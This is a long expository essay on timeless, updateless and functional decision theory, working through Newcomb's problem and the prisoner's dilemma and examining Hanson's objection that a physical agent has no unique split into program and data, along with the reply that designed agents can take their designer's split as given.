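# Whether timeless and updateless decision theory are only for agents that someone designs

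## Timeless and updateless decision theory, and the claim that they are for designed agents

According to timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), a rational agent chooses as if it determined the output of the program it runs. Do these theories apply to anyone who makes choices, or only to designed agents, whose designers will already have decided which part of the agent is the program?

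Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) became public in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, developed TDT, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer, developed UDT. Both men were trying to fix faults in two older theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). A few much-discussed puzzles show these faults most clearly.

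### The puzzles and the two older theories

In all these theories, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much the agent wants it) by the probability of that outcome under the option, then adds up the products. The theories differ on what "probability under the option" should mean.

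Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe it roughly as follows in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent faces two boxes and may take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor, often called Omega in this literature, has been right in 99% of her past forecasts of this kind. She put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box. She has since left, and the contents of the boxes can no longer change.

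Under EDT the agent uses ordinary conditional probability, which is the probability of each outcome given that the agent acted in a certain way. Given that the agent took only box B, the box is 99% likely to be full, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that the agent took both, box B is 99% likely to be empty, so taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box. With these sums of money, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

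Under CDT, only the effects of an act count. The act cannot change what is already in box B, so the probability p that the box is full is the same whichever act the agent considers. Taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. An agent who follows CDT therefore takes both, the predictor foresees this, and the agent usually gets $1,000.

Causal decision theorists know this and mostly do not mind. They usually reply that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people, and that nobody should draw lessons about rationality from a rigged game. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays according to what the agent will choose, regardless of how the agent reaches that choice, and that anyone can qualify for the money by predictably taking one box.

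EDT earns more than CDT in Newcomb's problem, but it does worse in the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, a lesion causes people both to love smoking and to develop a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent who enjoys smoking and follows CDT smokes, since abstaining cannot remove a lesion. An agent who follows EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, and so gives up a harmless pleasure without lowering its risk of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares want a single rule under which the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in this one.

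The prisoner's dilemma brings in a second chooser. Two players, kept apart, each either cooperate or defect, once, with these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | agent 3, other 3 | agent 0, other 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, other 0 | agent 1, other 1 |

The agent gets more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Neither player can influence the other, so an agent who follows CDT defects. Two such agents get 1 each, but they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

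EDT gives a different answer if the players resemble one another. Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth 3q, and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Cooperating is worth more when q is above 5/7, about 71%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* attributes the reversal to the switch from causal to conditional probabilities, which can favour cooperation where causal ones favour defection.

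Suppose the other player is a perfect psychological twin, with the same knowledge and way of reasoning. It seems mad for the agent to treat the twin's choice as a fixed fact about the world, but the agent does not cause that choice either. TDT and UDT are attempts to explain how the two choices are linked and how to use that link.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, summarized the theory in one sentence: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The agent should choose as though it also controlled what every other copy or simulation of that computation returns. An abstract computation is a procedure considered apart from whatever carries it out. Long division, for example, is the same procedure whether a child or a chip performs it. The logical output is the result that follows mathematically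 from the procedure, even before anyone has worked it out.

The same post contains a formula for the choice. In slightly tidied notation it is:

```
argmax      Σ       Utility(O) × P( this computation yields A  □→  O | rest of universe )
A in       O in
Actions    Outcomes
```

The formula follows the familiar recipe except inside the probability P. "Utility(O)" is how much the agent values outcome O, the sum runs over all outcomes, and "argmax" picks the action A with the largest sum. Inside P, "this computation" refers to the formula itself, as the agent calculates it. Yudkowsky calls this a Gödelian diagonal, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who built mathematical sentences that refer to themselves. The boxed arrow expresses the counterfactual that if this computation were to yield A, then O would come about. "Rest of universe" stands for the other facts that the agent takes into account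 while it supposes this.

To evaluate counterfactuals, Yudkowsky borrows a technique from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To find out what would happen if a node had a different value, one sets that node by hand, cuts the arrows leading into it, and traces the effects along the arrows leading out. In Yudkowsky's reconstruction, a follower of CDT sets the node for the physical act. The box's contents stay the same, because they depend on the agent's earlier source code by way of the forecast, and no arrow leads to them from the act. A follower of TDT instead sets the node for the logical output of the computation, which affects both the agent's act and the predictor's forecast. When the agent supposes that this output is "take both", the forecast changes too, and the box no longer contains the million.

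A day later, in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky argued for including such a node in the graph. Suppose the agent has read all of its own source code and the predictor's, but has not yet worked out what it will choose. It is unsure about both its act and box B, and the two uncertainties are correlated. In a causal graph, if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they must share an ancestor that the agent has not observed. That ancestor can't be the source code, because the agent has read it. The agent still doesn't know what the code will output, so Yudkowsky makes that output the common parent.

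Cutting the arrows into the node also prevents a contradiction. Suppose an agent can choose among seven actions, worth 1 to 7, and knows it is a maximiser. It has already worked out that the last action is worth 7. Now it considers the action worth 6 and reasons, "If I chose this one, it would have to be worth at least 7, because I always choose the best." The inference is valid, but it contradicts the fact that the action is worth 6. In TDT, the agent infers only what would follow from the supposed output, not the reasons that would have had to produce it.

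TDT separates an agent's program from its data. The program is the computation, and the data are its initial conditions, including the agent's preferences and what it knows. The agent treats the data as known and fixed while it varies the output. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent that can inspect its own preferences sees that it likes cigarettes, and from this it already learns whatever it could learn about the lesion from its habits. Deciding to smoke gives it no further evidence, so it smokes. Yudkowsky says that an agent that cannot observe its own utility function is "taking a step outside the timeless decision theory as formulated". An engineer could give a machine this kind of access to itself, which few people have.

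If the program yields "cooperate" against the twin, both players cooperate and the agent gets 3. If it yields "defect", both defect and the agent gets 1, so the agent cooperates. Yudkowsky's longer follow-up paper, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), lists cooperation in the one-shot dilemma among the theory's results, along with taking one box. All of this assumes that the agent can tell which computation it implements, and the formula contains no rule for finding that out.

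### Updateless decision theory

UDT separates program from data in its statement of the problem. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI, or more precisely its decision algorithm. The AI can read its own source code, S, which is the program. The data is a string of bits, X, containing all its memories and sensory inputs. It must return another string, Y, which is its decision.

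Wei Dai then asks what follows if S, on input X, returns Y and not some other string Z. The most direct consequence is that every program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will get Y back and continue accordingly. Some programs don't contain S but do contain a different subroutine that always gives the same results, and they will also run differently. This is logical dependence, a link between two outputs that holds because of what the programs compute, without either output causing the other.

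To get from programs to the physical world, Wei Dai treats the universe itself as a program with S somewhere inside it. The AI may not know which program its universe is, so its maker supplies a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, together with a utility function over the ways in which they might run. When an input X arrives, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It takes a possible output Y and supposes that S returns Y on input X.
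2. It examines the world programs and estimates how each would then run. This yields a probability for every combination of execution histories E1, E2, E3 and so on.
3. It multiplies each probability by the utility of that combination and adds up the products.
4. It repeats this for every possible output and returns the one with the highest total.

Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor, makes a world program of a few lines:

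```
def world():
    forecast = S("two boxes in front of me")
    box_B    = 1000000 if forecast == "one box" else 0
    choice   = S("two boxes in front of me")
    return box_B if choice == "one box" else box_B + 1000
```

S occurs twice with the same input, once in the predictor's simulation and once in the agent's body. If S outputs "one box", both lines receive "one box" and the program returns 1,000,000. If S outputs "both", the program returns 1,000. The calculation doesn't depend on the forecast coming before the choice. The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way, with two calls to S and totals of 3 and 1.

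What the input X includes matters a good deal here. If the twins' inputs include different memories, the world program contains two calls with different inputs, S(X1) and S(X2). The 2009 algorithm chooses an output for only one input at a time, so moving a memory from the program to the input, or the reverse, can change which other choosers the agent counts as giving the same answer it does. A later version of UDT has the agent choose a whole policy, which specifies what to do on every possible input.

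A conventional agent starts from a prior, the probabilities it holds before any observation, and updates them as evidence comes in. UDT is called "updateless" because the agent keeps its original weights on the world programs. A program that never calls S with input X, and does not depend on that output in any other way, runs the same whatever the agent does, so it does not affect the comparison and its probability need not be set to zero.

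*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a 2010 post by the LessWrong user AlephNeil, condenses this into the instruction to pick the strategy with the highest expected utility before conditioning on anything. The discussion below the post includes a worked example, Parfit's hitchhiker. A selfish traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who can predict people's behaviour will give her a lift only if she is going to pay him once they reach the city. Suppose being left behind is worth 0, reaching the city is worth 10, and paying costs 1. Once she is in the city, refusing to pay gives her 10 and paying gives her 9, so she refuses if she reasons from her current position. Evaluated from the outset, however, a strategy of paying is worth 9 and one of refusing is worth 0, because the driver never stops for someone who will refuse. An agent who follows UDT therefore pays. An agent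 who follows TDT also pays, using the counterfactual "if I had decided not to pay, he would have left me there".

An agent that gives up updating still uses evidence. In another of Wei Dai's examples, an AI must state the probability that each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls will be red, and it is scored on the accuracy of its probabilities. X is the list of draws so far. The best output is 1/2 for an empty list, 4/9 for a list with one red ball and 3/8 for a list with two. Bayesian updating would give the same numbers, but the algorithm finds them by working out which answer to each list scores best over all the orders in which the balls might come out.

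Wei Dai did not present the design as finished. Step 2 relies on what he calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical facts one has not yet worked out. Nobody had such a method. He considered translating somebody's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs a second major open problem, but he had little trouble identifying S. In the discussion of AlephNeil's post, he explains that S stands for the agent's actual source code, which the agent knows through quining, a programming trick that lets a program produce its own complete text. This is a reasonable assumption for a program that somebody has written.

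### Functional decision theory, the family name

Since 2017 much of the literature has used a third name, functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares define it by analogy with CDT. Where a follower of CDT supposes a different act and changes whatever the act causes, a follower of FDT supposes a different output of her decision function and changes whatever depends on that output. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, which covers logical dependence and includes causal dependence as a special case. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Timeless Decision Theory*, last edited in 2025 by Abram Demski, describes FDT as an attempt at an umbrella term for TDT, UDT and their relatives. According to the entry, Wei Dai declined to be a co-author of the FDT paper because he thought of UDT as closer in spirit to EDT, while the paper relies on the idea that a computation exerts something like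 causal influence. FDT leaves open whether the agent should update on what she observes.

Under its new name, functional decision theory (FDT), the theory still separates program from data. The 2017 paper writes it as a function FDT(P, G, x), where P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is her observations. The function is the program, and P, G and x are the data. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes an agent as an instance of a decision algorithm combined with credences (degrees of belief) and utilities.

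Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to work out the graph G from observation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. For now they require that somebody supply the graph, just as a follower of CDT needs a causal graph before she can start. But whoever draws an arrow from the agent's function to another player's act has already judged that the player runs the same function, or one tied to it.

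### The designer reply

In October 2009 the economist Robin Hanson objected that there is no single correct way to divide a physical thing into program and data, so advice that starts from "the program you run" could turn out to be many conflicting pieces of advice. One answer he received, which can be called the designer reply, has three steps.

1. TDT and UDT are meant for agents that we design.
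2. In designing such an agent, we will in all likelihood have divided it into program and data.
3. When the agent begins to use the theory, it can take that split as given.

These are different kinds of claims. Step 1 is about what the theories are for. Step 2 is a forecast about engineering, which an engineer might disprove by building something with no clear division in it. Only step 3 bears on rationality, because under it the agent may rely on a choice it did not make.

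Step 1 fits some of the founding texts better than others. Wei Dai's post is about an AI from the start, and the algorithm it describes has its list of world programs already coded in. Yudkowsky's one-sentence version addresses any reader as "you". By 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares were presenting FDT as a normative principle for action in general, and they illustrated it with prisoners, smokers and a hitchhiker, none of whom were designed. If the designer reply is right, it defends a narrower theory than the one they proposed.

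The reply also conflates two questions that can have different answers. The first is whether a running agent may rely on its designer's split when it decides what to do. The second is whether the designer can use the same theory to choose the design, including the split. Wei Dai was concerned with the designer's problem from the start. He says that the answer to his question cannot be "Run S", because he wants to know what S should be. The agent already has S when it starts to reason, but the designer has to choose S by some other means.

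How an agent gets its decision procedure affects which procedure it ends up with. Yudkowsky considers an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and can rewrite its own decision procedure at seven in the morning. Predictors who examine its code after seven will respond to the new code, so it writes rules for dealing with them that match timeless decision theory (TDT). For a predictor who examined its code before seven, it keeps CDT and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because nothing it writes now can cause that forecast to change. The agent sees no reason to revise the new procedure again, so it permanently treats predictors differently depending on whether they examined its code before or after seven. A designer who reasoned by TDT would have no reason to include this distinction.

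Designers may themselves reason by TDT when they decide what to build. In the comments under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky supposes that civilisations which succeed in building a safe AI will mostly ask themselves "Should I build TDT" knowing that other civilisations' decisions are correlated with their own. People who ask the question this way are already treating their choice as one output of a computation that runs in many places. They need to know which computation that is, though no designer has divided them into program and data.

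## A physical body that can be read as many programs

Robin Hanson made his objection in a short post, *What Program Are You?*, which appeared on LessWrong on 12 October 2009 and has 43 comments (GreaterWrong, 2009). One of those comments gave the designer reply, and the first arguments for and against that reply are in the same thread.

Hanson starts from the wording of TDT, where Yudkowsky distinguishes "the computation" that an agent implements from its input or initial state, as if every physical object could be divided into the two in only one way. Hanson answers that "there is no unique program that corresponds to any physical object". He writes an object O as O = ⟨P, D⟩, where P is a program and D is the data it runs on, and notes that many such pairs describe the same object. If P is the laws of physics, then D is the arrangement of the object's particles and fields, and a person,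 a teapot and a predictor all run the same program. Alternatively, each distinct physical state can be treated as a program of its own, with no data. Hanson sees an astronomical number of other ways to divide the object between these extremes.

A very simple machine can also be read as several programs. A device that works out 3 + 4 and displays 7 could be running "add" with 3 and 4 as the data, "add 3" with 4 as the data, or "display 7" with no data. All three descriptions fit everything the device does, but each one gives a different set of other devices that run the same program. For example, a machine that works out 3 + 10 shares the program "add 3" but not "display 7".

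An agent that follows TDT has to know which other things run its program, because it chooses as though it determined all their outputs. Hanson concludes that such an agent can't begin until it has divided itself, and that different divisions may lead to different decisions.

### Newcomb's problem under three splits

Newcomb's problem provides an example, though Hanson did not work through one. Box A holds $1,000, box B holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

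Suppose the agent takes its program to be the laws of physics, which turn one arrangement of matter into the next. The laws operate on different data in the agent's arm, the predictor's brain and the banknotes, so an agent that thinks it determines their output can suppose a separate output for each. It can suppose that the predictor fills box B and that its own arm then reaches for both boxes. That combination is worth $1,001,000, more than any other, so the agent takes both boxes. But it controls only its arm. The predictor has usually foreseen the choice and left box B empty, so the agent leaves with $1,000.

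Now suppose the agent takes its whole physical state to be its program. Nothing else is in exactly that state. The predictor may have a good model of the agent, but a model that is wrong 1% of the time is not an atom-for-atom duplicate. Even the agent she examined yesterday was in a different state, and so ran a different program. When the agent supposes that its program gives a different output, only its own act changes. The probability p that box B is full stays fixed, so the agent reasons as it would under CDT and again takes both boxes.

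In the third split, the program is the agent's decision procedure, and the data are a description of the problem and the agent's preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of split in mind when they write that the agent has, in effect, a twin inside the predictor's mind. The predictor's model runs the same procedure on the same data. When the agent supposes that the procedure yields "one box", it also supposes that box B is 99% likely to be full, and it takes one box.

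| Program | Data | What changes when the agent supposes another output | Value of one box | Value of both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | Arrangement of particles | Anything the agent likes, including the forecast | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both |
| Whole physical state | None | The agent's act alone | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both |
| Decision procedure | Problem and preferences | The act and, 99% of the time, the forecast | $990,000 | $11,000 | One |

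If we read the agent's program as the laws of physics, the agent still takes both boxes even if a defender of TDT requires another instance to share the agent's data as well as its program. Anything that runs those laws on the same arrangement of particles is an exact physical duplicate of the agent, so the first row of the table then gives the same result as the second.

Both extremes look silly and could be forbidden, but splits nearer the middle are harder to dismiss. Suppose the predictor studied the agent last week, and the agent now remembers this morning's breakfast. An engineer could reasonably treat that memory as part of the program or part of the data. If it is part of the program, last week's agent ran a different program, so the agent treats the forecast as fixed and takes both boxes. If it is part of the data, the agent can choose a policy of taking one box whatever it had for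 breakfast. That policy also covers last week's agent, so the agent takes one box.

The agent might avoid the difficulty by working out that breakfast has no bearing on its choice. Yudkowsky answered Hanson similarly, saying that an agent does not need a split if it reasons soundly about such connections. Several other commenters accepted that the agent does need one and argued about whether this was a fault in the theory.

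### The designer's split

Under the designer reply, a body has no single correct split, but we can use one that somebody has already made. An engineer who writes a decision procedure and keeps the description of each problem in a separate file has chosen the split in the third row of the table, so the agent she builds takes one box.

Another commenter made a similar point without mentioning designers. On this view, TDT and UDT assume that an agent starts, for whatever reason, with a given split. An agent that started with a different split would be a different agent, so its decisions may unsurprisingly differ.

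This shows that the theory doesn't contradict itself. An onlooker can read a body in any of Hanson's ways, but an agent that reasons about its own program must have one reading stored in it, and it acts on that reading. But this doesn't help anyone choose which reading to store. Against the same predictor, agents built on the first two rows of the table earn $11,000 on average, and an agent built on the third earns $990,000. A designer who knows only that these agents are different still has no reason to build one rather than another.

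One objection to the designer reply was that any division into program and data is arbitrary. Many programming languages don't have this division. In Lisp, for example, a program is a list, the same structure that holds ordinary data, so a program can build a new list and then run it. *Program vs Data*, a teaching page from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, explains that computer memory likewise holds both programs and data as ones and zeros. A machine directed to the address of some data will try to execute it, though it probably won't get far.

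The same commenter mentioned universal Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed table of rules and a tape that it reads and writes. A universal one, U, can imitate any other machine M if its tape begins with a description of M. For any input x:

```
U(description of M, x) = M(x)
```

With the same marks on the tape, one can treat U's table as the program and everything on the tape as data, or treat M as the program and only x as data.

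The same choice arises for an agent written in Python. Its program could be either the decision procedure or the Python interpreter, the software that carries out Python instructions. If it is the interpreter, the decision procedure is part of the data. An agent that took the interpreter to be its program would choose as though it determined the output of every Python program that runs on that interpreter anywhere, as in Hanson's laws-of-physics case but on a smaller scale.

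The commenter is right about languages and machines, but a designer can avoid the difficulty. She can run M on U and record, where the agent will find it, that she means M by "your program". The agent can then rely on the record, even though nobody could have worked out her meaning by inspecting the tape.

The objection is stronger against the prediction that designers will very likely have made the split already. Engineers separate code from data to make a system easy to update or quick to run. Nothing guarantees that this is the division a decision theory needs, since the engineer who stored the breakfast memory, for example, was probably not thinking about predictors.

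A recorded split can also go out of date. An agent that rewrites its own code treats its program as data while editing it, then runs the result. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies several versions of UDT as part of work on AI systems that might modify themselves. He asks which properties of an agent persist over time, because a designer who installs a safeguard also needs the system not to be motivated to remove it. His work supports the designer reply in one respect, since it treats UDT as something to build into a machine. But if the machine relies on its designer's split, that split also has to persist.

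An agent with a stored split between program and data can apply TDT to any decision it encounters, including Newcomb's problem and buying insurance. The commenter who raised the point about languages also objected that, while there might be a special decision theory for how to write a program, it would not be a general theory that applied to all other decisions. But TDT is limited in the kinds of agent it covers, not the kinds of decision, because it can't be applied to someone until somebody has divided them into program and data.

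### The comparison with a prior

A commenter defended the designer reply by comparing the split to a prior. Bayesians have a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, but the rule does not determine which probabilities to start from. Suppose two people watch a coin being tossed, and one starts out 50% sure that it has two heads while the other is 1% sure. After three heads in a row, the rule raises these probabilities to about 89% and 7%. Both people can use the rule because each already has a prior. Similarly, the commenter argued, an agent that already has a split for some part of itself can apply TDT or UDT to that part. It can then use the theory to divide the rest of itself, or even to reconsider the original split and choose a new one.

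The response was that when a solution depends on an unknown probability distribution, people can say "prior" to avoid investigating further. In its example from game theory, a naive Bayesian tells each player to form a prior over the opponent's moves and choose the best response to it. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who expects rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each should then always play paper. But an opponent who can follow this reasoning will play scissors. Asking where the players' expectations should come from, which someone who stops at "prior" never does, leads toward the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies such that no player gains by changing only their own. In this game, that means playing each move a third of the time.

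The defender agreed that the origin of priors is worth investigating, and claimed only that people can use Bayesianism in the meantime. That claim is true, and an agent can likewise start calculating without a justified split.

The comparison is weaker once evidence arrives, because evidence tends to correct a bad prior but need not correct a bad split. After twenty heads in a row, both people watching the coin are more than 99.9% sure that it has two heads. An agent that takes its whole physical state to be its program could face Newcomb's problem a thousand times and find box B empty nearly every time. It would learn that p is close to zero, but taking both boxes would still be worth $1,000 more than taking one, so it would keep taking both.

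Reconsidering the split would help this agent only with forecasts made afterwards, as with Yudkowsky's causal agent that rewrites its code at seven in the morning. It would still take both boxes wherever the predictor had already made her forecast. The split an agent starts with can therefore permanently affect the one it finally adopts.

The same comparison came up again in the later debate about FDT. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that nothing in the world settles which algorithm a physical process carries out, so the implications of FDT are deeply indeterminate. A commenter replied that this should alarm Bayesians less than others, because Bayesians already regard the probabilities that represent a problem as deeply indeterminate. The commenter conceded that more indeterminacy is still worse, since having many ways to go wrong is no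 reason to accept more. This concession matters for TDT and UDT because an agent that follows either theory needs both a prior and a split.

### One more input among several

A commenter who agreed that Hanson had found a real problem asked what was wrong with treating the split as an external input until somebody solved it. Users of EDT already have to supply a prior and a utility function, and users of CDT have to supply a set of causal relations as well. The commenter thought the right split was intuitively obvious in most decision problems, even though nobody could yet state the criteria for it, and asked Hanson for an example where it wasn't obvious.

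The answer was that it is rarely obvious which part of a person is program and which is data. This leaves open whether there are any constraints on acceptable divisions, and whether it is all right to act as if one controlled every physical object.

The next suggestion was to agree at least on the clear cases. If a crash-test dummy in the agent's place would behave in the same way, the behaviour belongs to the data. Someone who falls off a cliff accelerates downwards as a dummy would, so her program doesn't produce the fall. If she writes down a plan and then carries it out with her own muscles, that is her program. The dummy test rules out the laws of physics as anyone's program, because those laws also move dummies. It doesn't settle whether the memory of breakfast belongs to the program or the data, because a dummy has no memories and makes no choices.

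CDT is not a complete theory either. In the same thread, Yudkowsky complained that the probabilities of what would follow from each act, where the theory does its interesting work, fall as "manna from heaven" in the philosopher James Joyce's book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. He also called TDT a partial solution, since it tells the agent to use Pearl's method for working out counterfactuals but not how to obtain the particular causal graph. If CDT is acceptable even though it must be given a causal graph, the fact that TDT must be given a split does not automatically count against it.

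It is easier to see how to check a causal relation, though. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes CDT as restricting causation to the physical dynamics of the universe. If a follower of CDT doubts that a switch controls a lamp, she can flip the switch.

A designer can test a split in a comparable way if she knows which predictor her agent will meet. She could build a hundred agents with the same decision procedure and different memories of breakfast, and another hundred with the same memory and different procedures, and show them all to the predictor. If the forecasts vary with the procedure and not with the memory, she has good reason to count the memory as data. An agent already standing in front of the boxes cannot run this experiment on itself. One result also wouldn't settle the matter for every predictor, because Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to work from a mental model,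 notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and these may not capture the same parts of the agent.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether FDT needs an input of this kind. When a follower of FDT supposes that her decision function has a different output from its actual one, she supposes something mathematically false. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why she should not instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This statement is true of some possible agents and false of others, whether or not they follow FDT. She could consider it without knowing where her program ends and her data begin. She would still have to say what else would be different if she were that kind of agent, including what the predictor would have put in the box.

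Schwarz also notices that Yudkowsky and Soares assume an agent who is certain that she follows FDT and who holds this fixed in everything she supposes. He finds that they give no reason for the assumption. A machine can easily satisfy it if its maker has told it which rule it runs, so the designer reply helps somewhat here, though its author didn't mention this. Someone who wavers between FDT and CDT lacks that certainty, whatever split she uses.

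### Where a causal agent ends

Hanson's case of an agent that acts as if it controlled all physical objects led to an exchange about personal identity. A commenter said that someone who takes the laws of physics as her program thinks she is the universe, while someone who takes her momentary state as her program denies that she is the person she was five minutes ago. The commenter found it natural for people with such different ideas of themselves to decide differently. The reply was that a theory of how people do behave can use whatever identity they assign themselves, but a theory of how agents should behave, if identity is central to it, also has to say which identity they should assign.

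In response, a commenter asked whether CDT also needs a theory of identity, and why controlling all physical objects should be puzzling under TDT and UDT but not under CDT. An agent who follows CDT chooses from a list of options, and she needs some idea of who she is before she can make that list. In the prisoner's dilemma, she could identify with both players. She would then choose among four pairs of moves, and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she would follow CDT by picking the pair in which she defects and the other player cooperates. Nobody applies CDT this way, but its formula allows it.

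Other commenters took the point further. One suggested that all decision theories start from a world that somebody has divided into things with properties an agent can change. They also need criteria for when two things are the same, and a way to divide up events to assign payoffs to. Another commenter asked whether it bothered anyone that there isn't even a unique way to divide the world into physical objects. If so, picking out Hanson's O is already a choice, before anyone splits it into P and D. Economists occasionally meet the same problem when they ask whether to treat a household as one agent or as several people.

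The comparison with CDT shows that every decision theory assumes some boundary. But ordinary CDT, as one commenter noted, does not depend on dividing agents into programs and data, and its advice rarely depends on exactly where the boundary lies. An agent chooses the same boxes whether she ends at her skin or includes her gloves. A theory can even depend openly on an arbitrary line without much harm. Disposition-based decision theory, which one commenter mentioned, has to separate an agent's initial state from its later activity, but the exact point of separation doesn't matter as long as it is early enough. TDT's dependence on a split would be just as harmless if all reasonable splits led to the same choice, but an agent that can't tell whether breakfast matters will choose differently depending on where its designer put the memory.

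TDT can't use CDT's boundary between agent and world either. A follower of CDT counts her own body's movements as her choice and treats the other player's as part of the world. A follower of TDT must also count the predictor's model of her, which is outside her body, because the theory's whole advantage in Newcomb's problem comes from counting it. But she must leave out the boxes, the banknotes and the rest of the predictor, which are outside her body too. To separate the model from these, she needs to know what her program is, which CDT doesn't require.

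### Missing inputs and generality

A theory can need an input that it doesn't supply without being any less general. CDT doesn't explain how to discover causes, but its advocates offer it to anyone who has beliefs about what her acts would cause, and practically everyone who acts on purpose has such beliefs. A theory covers fewer agents when some of them lack the input, or have several candidates for it and no reason to prefer one.

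This makes the designer reply more restrictive than the suggestion that the split is one more input. That suggestion leaves the source of the split open, so it might come from a designer, from the agent's own reflection or from a theory that nobody has worked out yet. The designer reply requires a designer, which many agents don't have. It gives a definite answer for machines with a recorded split, but anyone who accepts it must give up the claim that the decision theories can advise every agent.

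Even for those machines, the theory requires more than the designer's split. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the AI has to find every place where the program of its universe calls S, the AI's own source code. It also has to consider looser connections, such as a subroutine that returns only the first bit of S's output, or one that agrees with S on only some inputs. This is easy in a few lines of code for Newcomb's problem, because whoever writes them types S into the line for the forecast. A description of the universe in terms of particles contains no such line. The designer divided only the agent into program and data, and people can still read the predictor's brain, a physical object like the agent's body, as many different programs. The agent should expect a full box only if something in the predictor's head runs the agent's program or one linked to it.

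## Two prisoners and two calculators, and when machines run the same program

Even when its designer's split is on record, an agent still has to work out what else depends on its program's output. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that sound logical inference is enough for this, whichever program the agent takes itself to be running.

### One calculator with several readings

Yudkowsky stressed that "this computation" in the TDT formula means the formula and not the agent's whole brain. The agent is unsure about one mathematical fact: which action the formula picks out. It supposes that the formula has a certain output and infers what else would follow, rather than starting from a class of similar computations. People often summarise TDT as advice to treat all computations similar to oneself as having the same output, which Yudkowsky called a gloss.

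In his example, someone who knows a pocket calculator's circuit diagram, but not the answer to 3 + 3, types in the sum and sees a 6. She can conclude that 3 + 3 = 6, that circuits of this design display a 6 after these key presses, that 3 + 3 is even, or that 2 × 3 is 6. At first, what she can predict about a second calculator may depend on which conclusion she draws. Thinking about the circuit lets her predict what another calculator of the same design will display, even if the design is faulty. Thinking about the sum lets her predict what a calculator of a different design will display, as long as it adds correctly. If she notes only that the answer is even, she can rule out a 7 but not an 8. All these conclusions can be true together. If two of them contradicted each other, her logic would contain a mistake, and choosing a different conclusion wouldn't fix it.

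Hanson's many programs then become true descriptions of one body, and the agent may use all of them at once. The agent might fail to notice that another machine reasons the same way. Both machines then do worse because they share the same weak logic, but neither contradicts itself.

Yudkowsky also answered Hanson's worry about an agent that seems to control the laws of physics. The agent could learn something about those laws by supposing that it gives a particular output only if it already knew that the laws ruled out one of its options. But then it would know that the formula doesn't yield that option, so the option isn't the best one and the agent can drop it.

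TDT relies on a module that can reason about impossible situations. Nobody had built one, and Yudkowsky called it magic as a reminder that he didn't understand it. Mathematicians reason in a similar way. They accepted that the Taniyama conjecture, a claim about certain curves, implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true. They wouldn't say in the same sense that 2 = 1 implies the theorem, although in formal logic a false statement implies everything. Yudkowsky had no algorithm that could distinguish these two kinds of implication.

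Yudkowsky also left open what "this computation" means for an agent that can only approximate the formula. A real machine lacks the computing power to sum over every possible outcome, so its output may differ from the exact answer, and "this computation" could mean either the exact formula or the machine's approximation of it. Two machines might approximate the same formula, one for a second and the other for a minute. Each will treat the other's choice as tied to its own if it chooses as though it set the formula's output, but it may not if it chooses as though it set only its own approximation. A designer could write either rule into her machine, but Yudkowsky's answer doesn't specify which.

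### Two prisoners with different data

Yudkowsky asked for a specific case where it matters which computation an agent takes itself to be, given that the agent may draw any sound mathematical inference. A commenter offered a prisoner's dilemma in which both players run the same program on different data. Should a player think of itself as controlling both moves, or only its own?

With the payoffs used so far, an agent that thinks it sets both moves expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that thinks it sets only its own move assigns some fixed probability p to the other player cooperating. Since a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. Defecting is worth p + 1 more, so this agent defects whatever p is.

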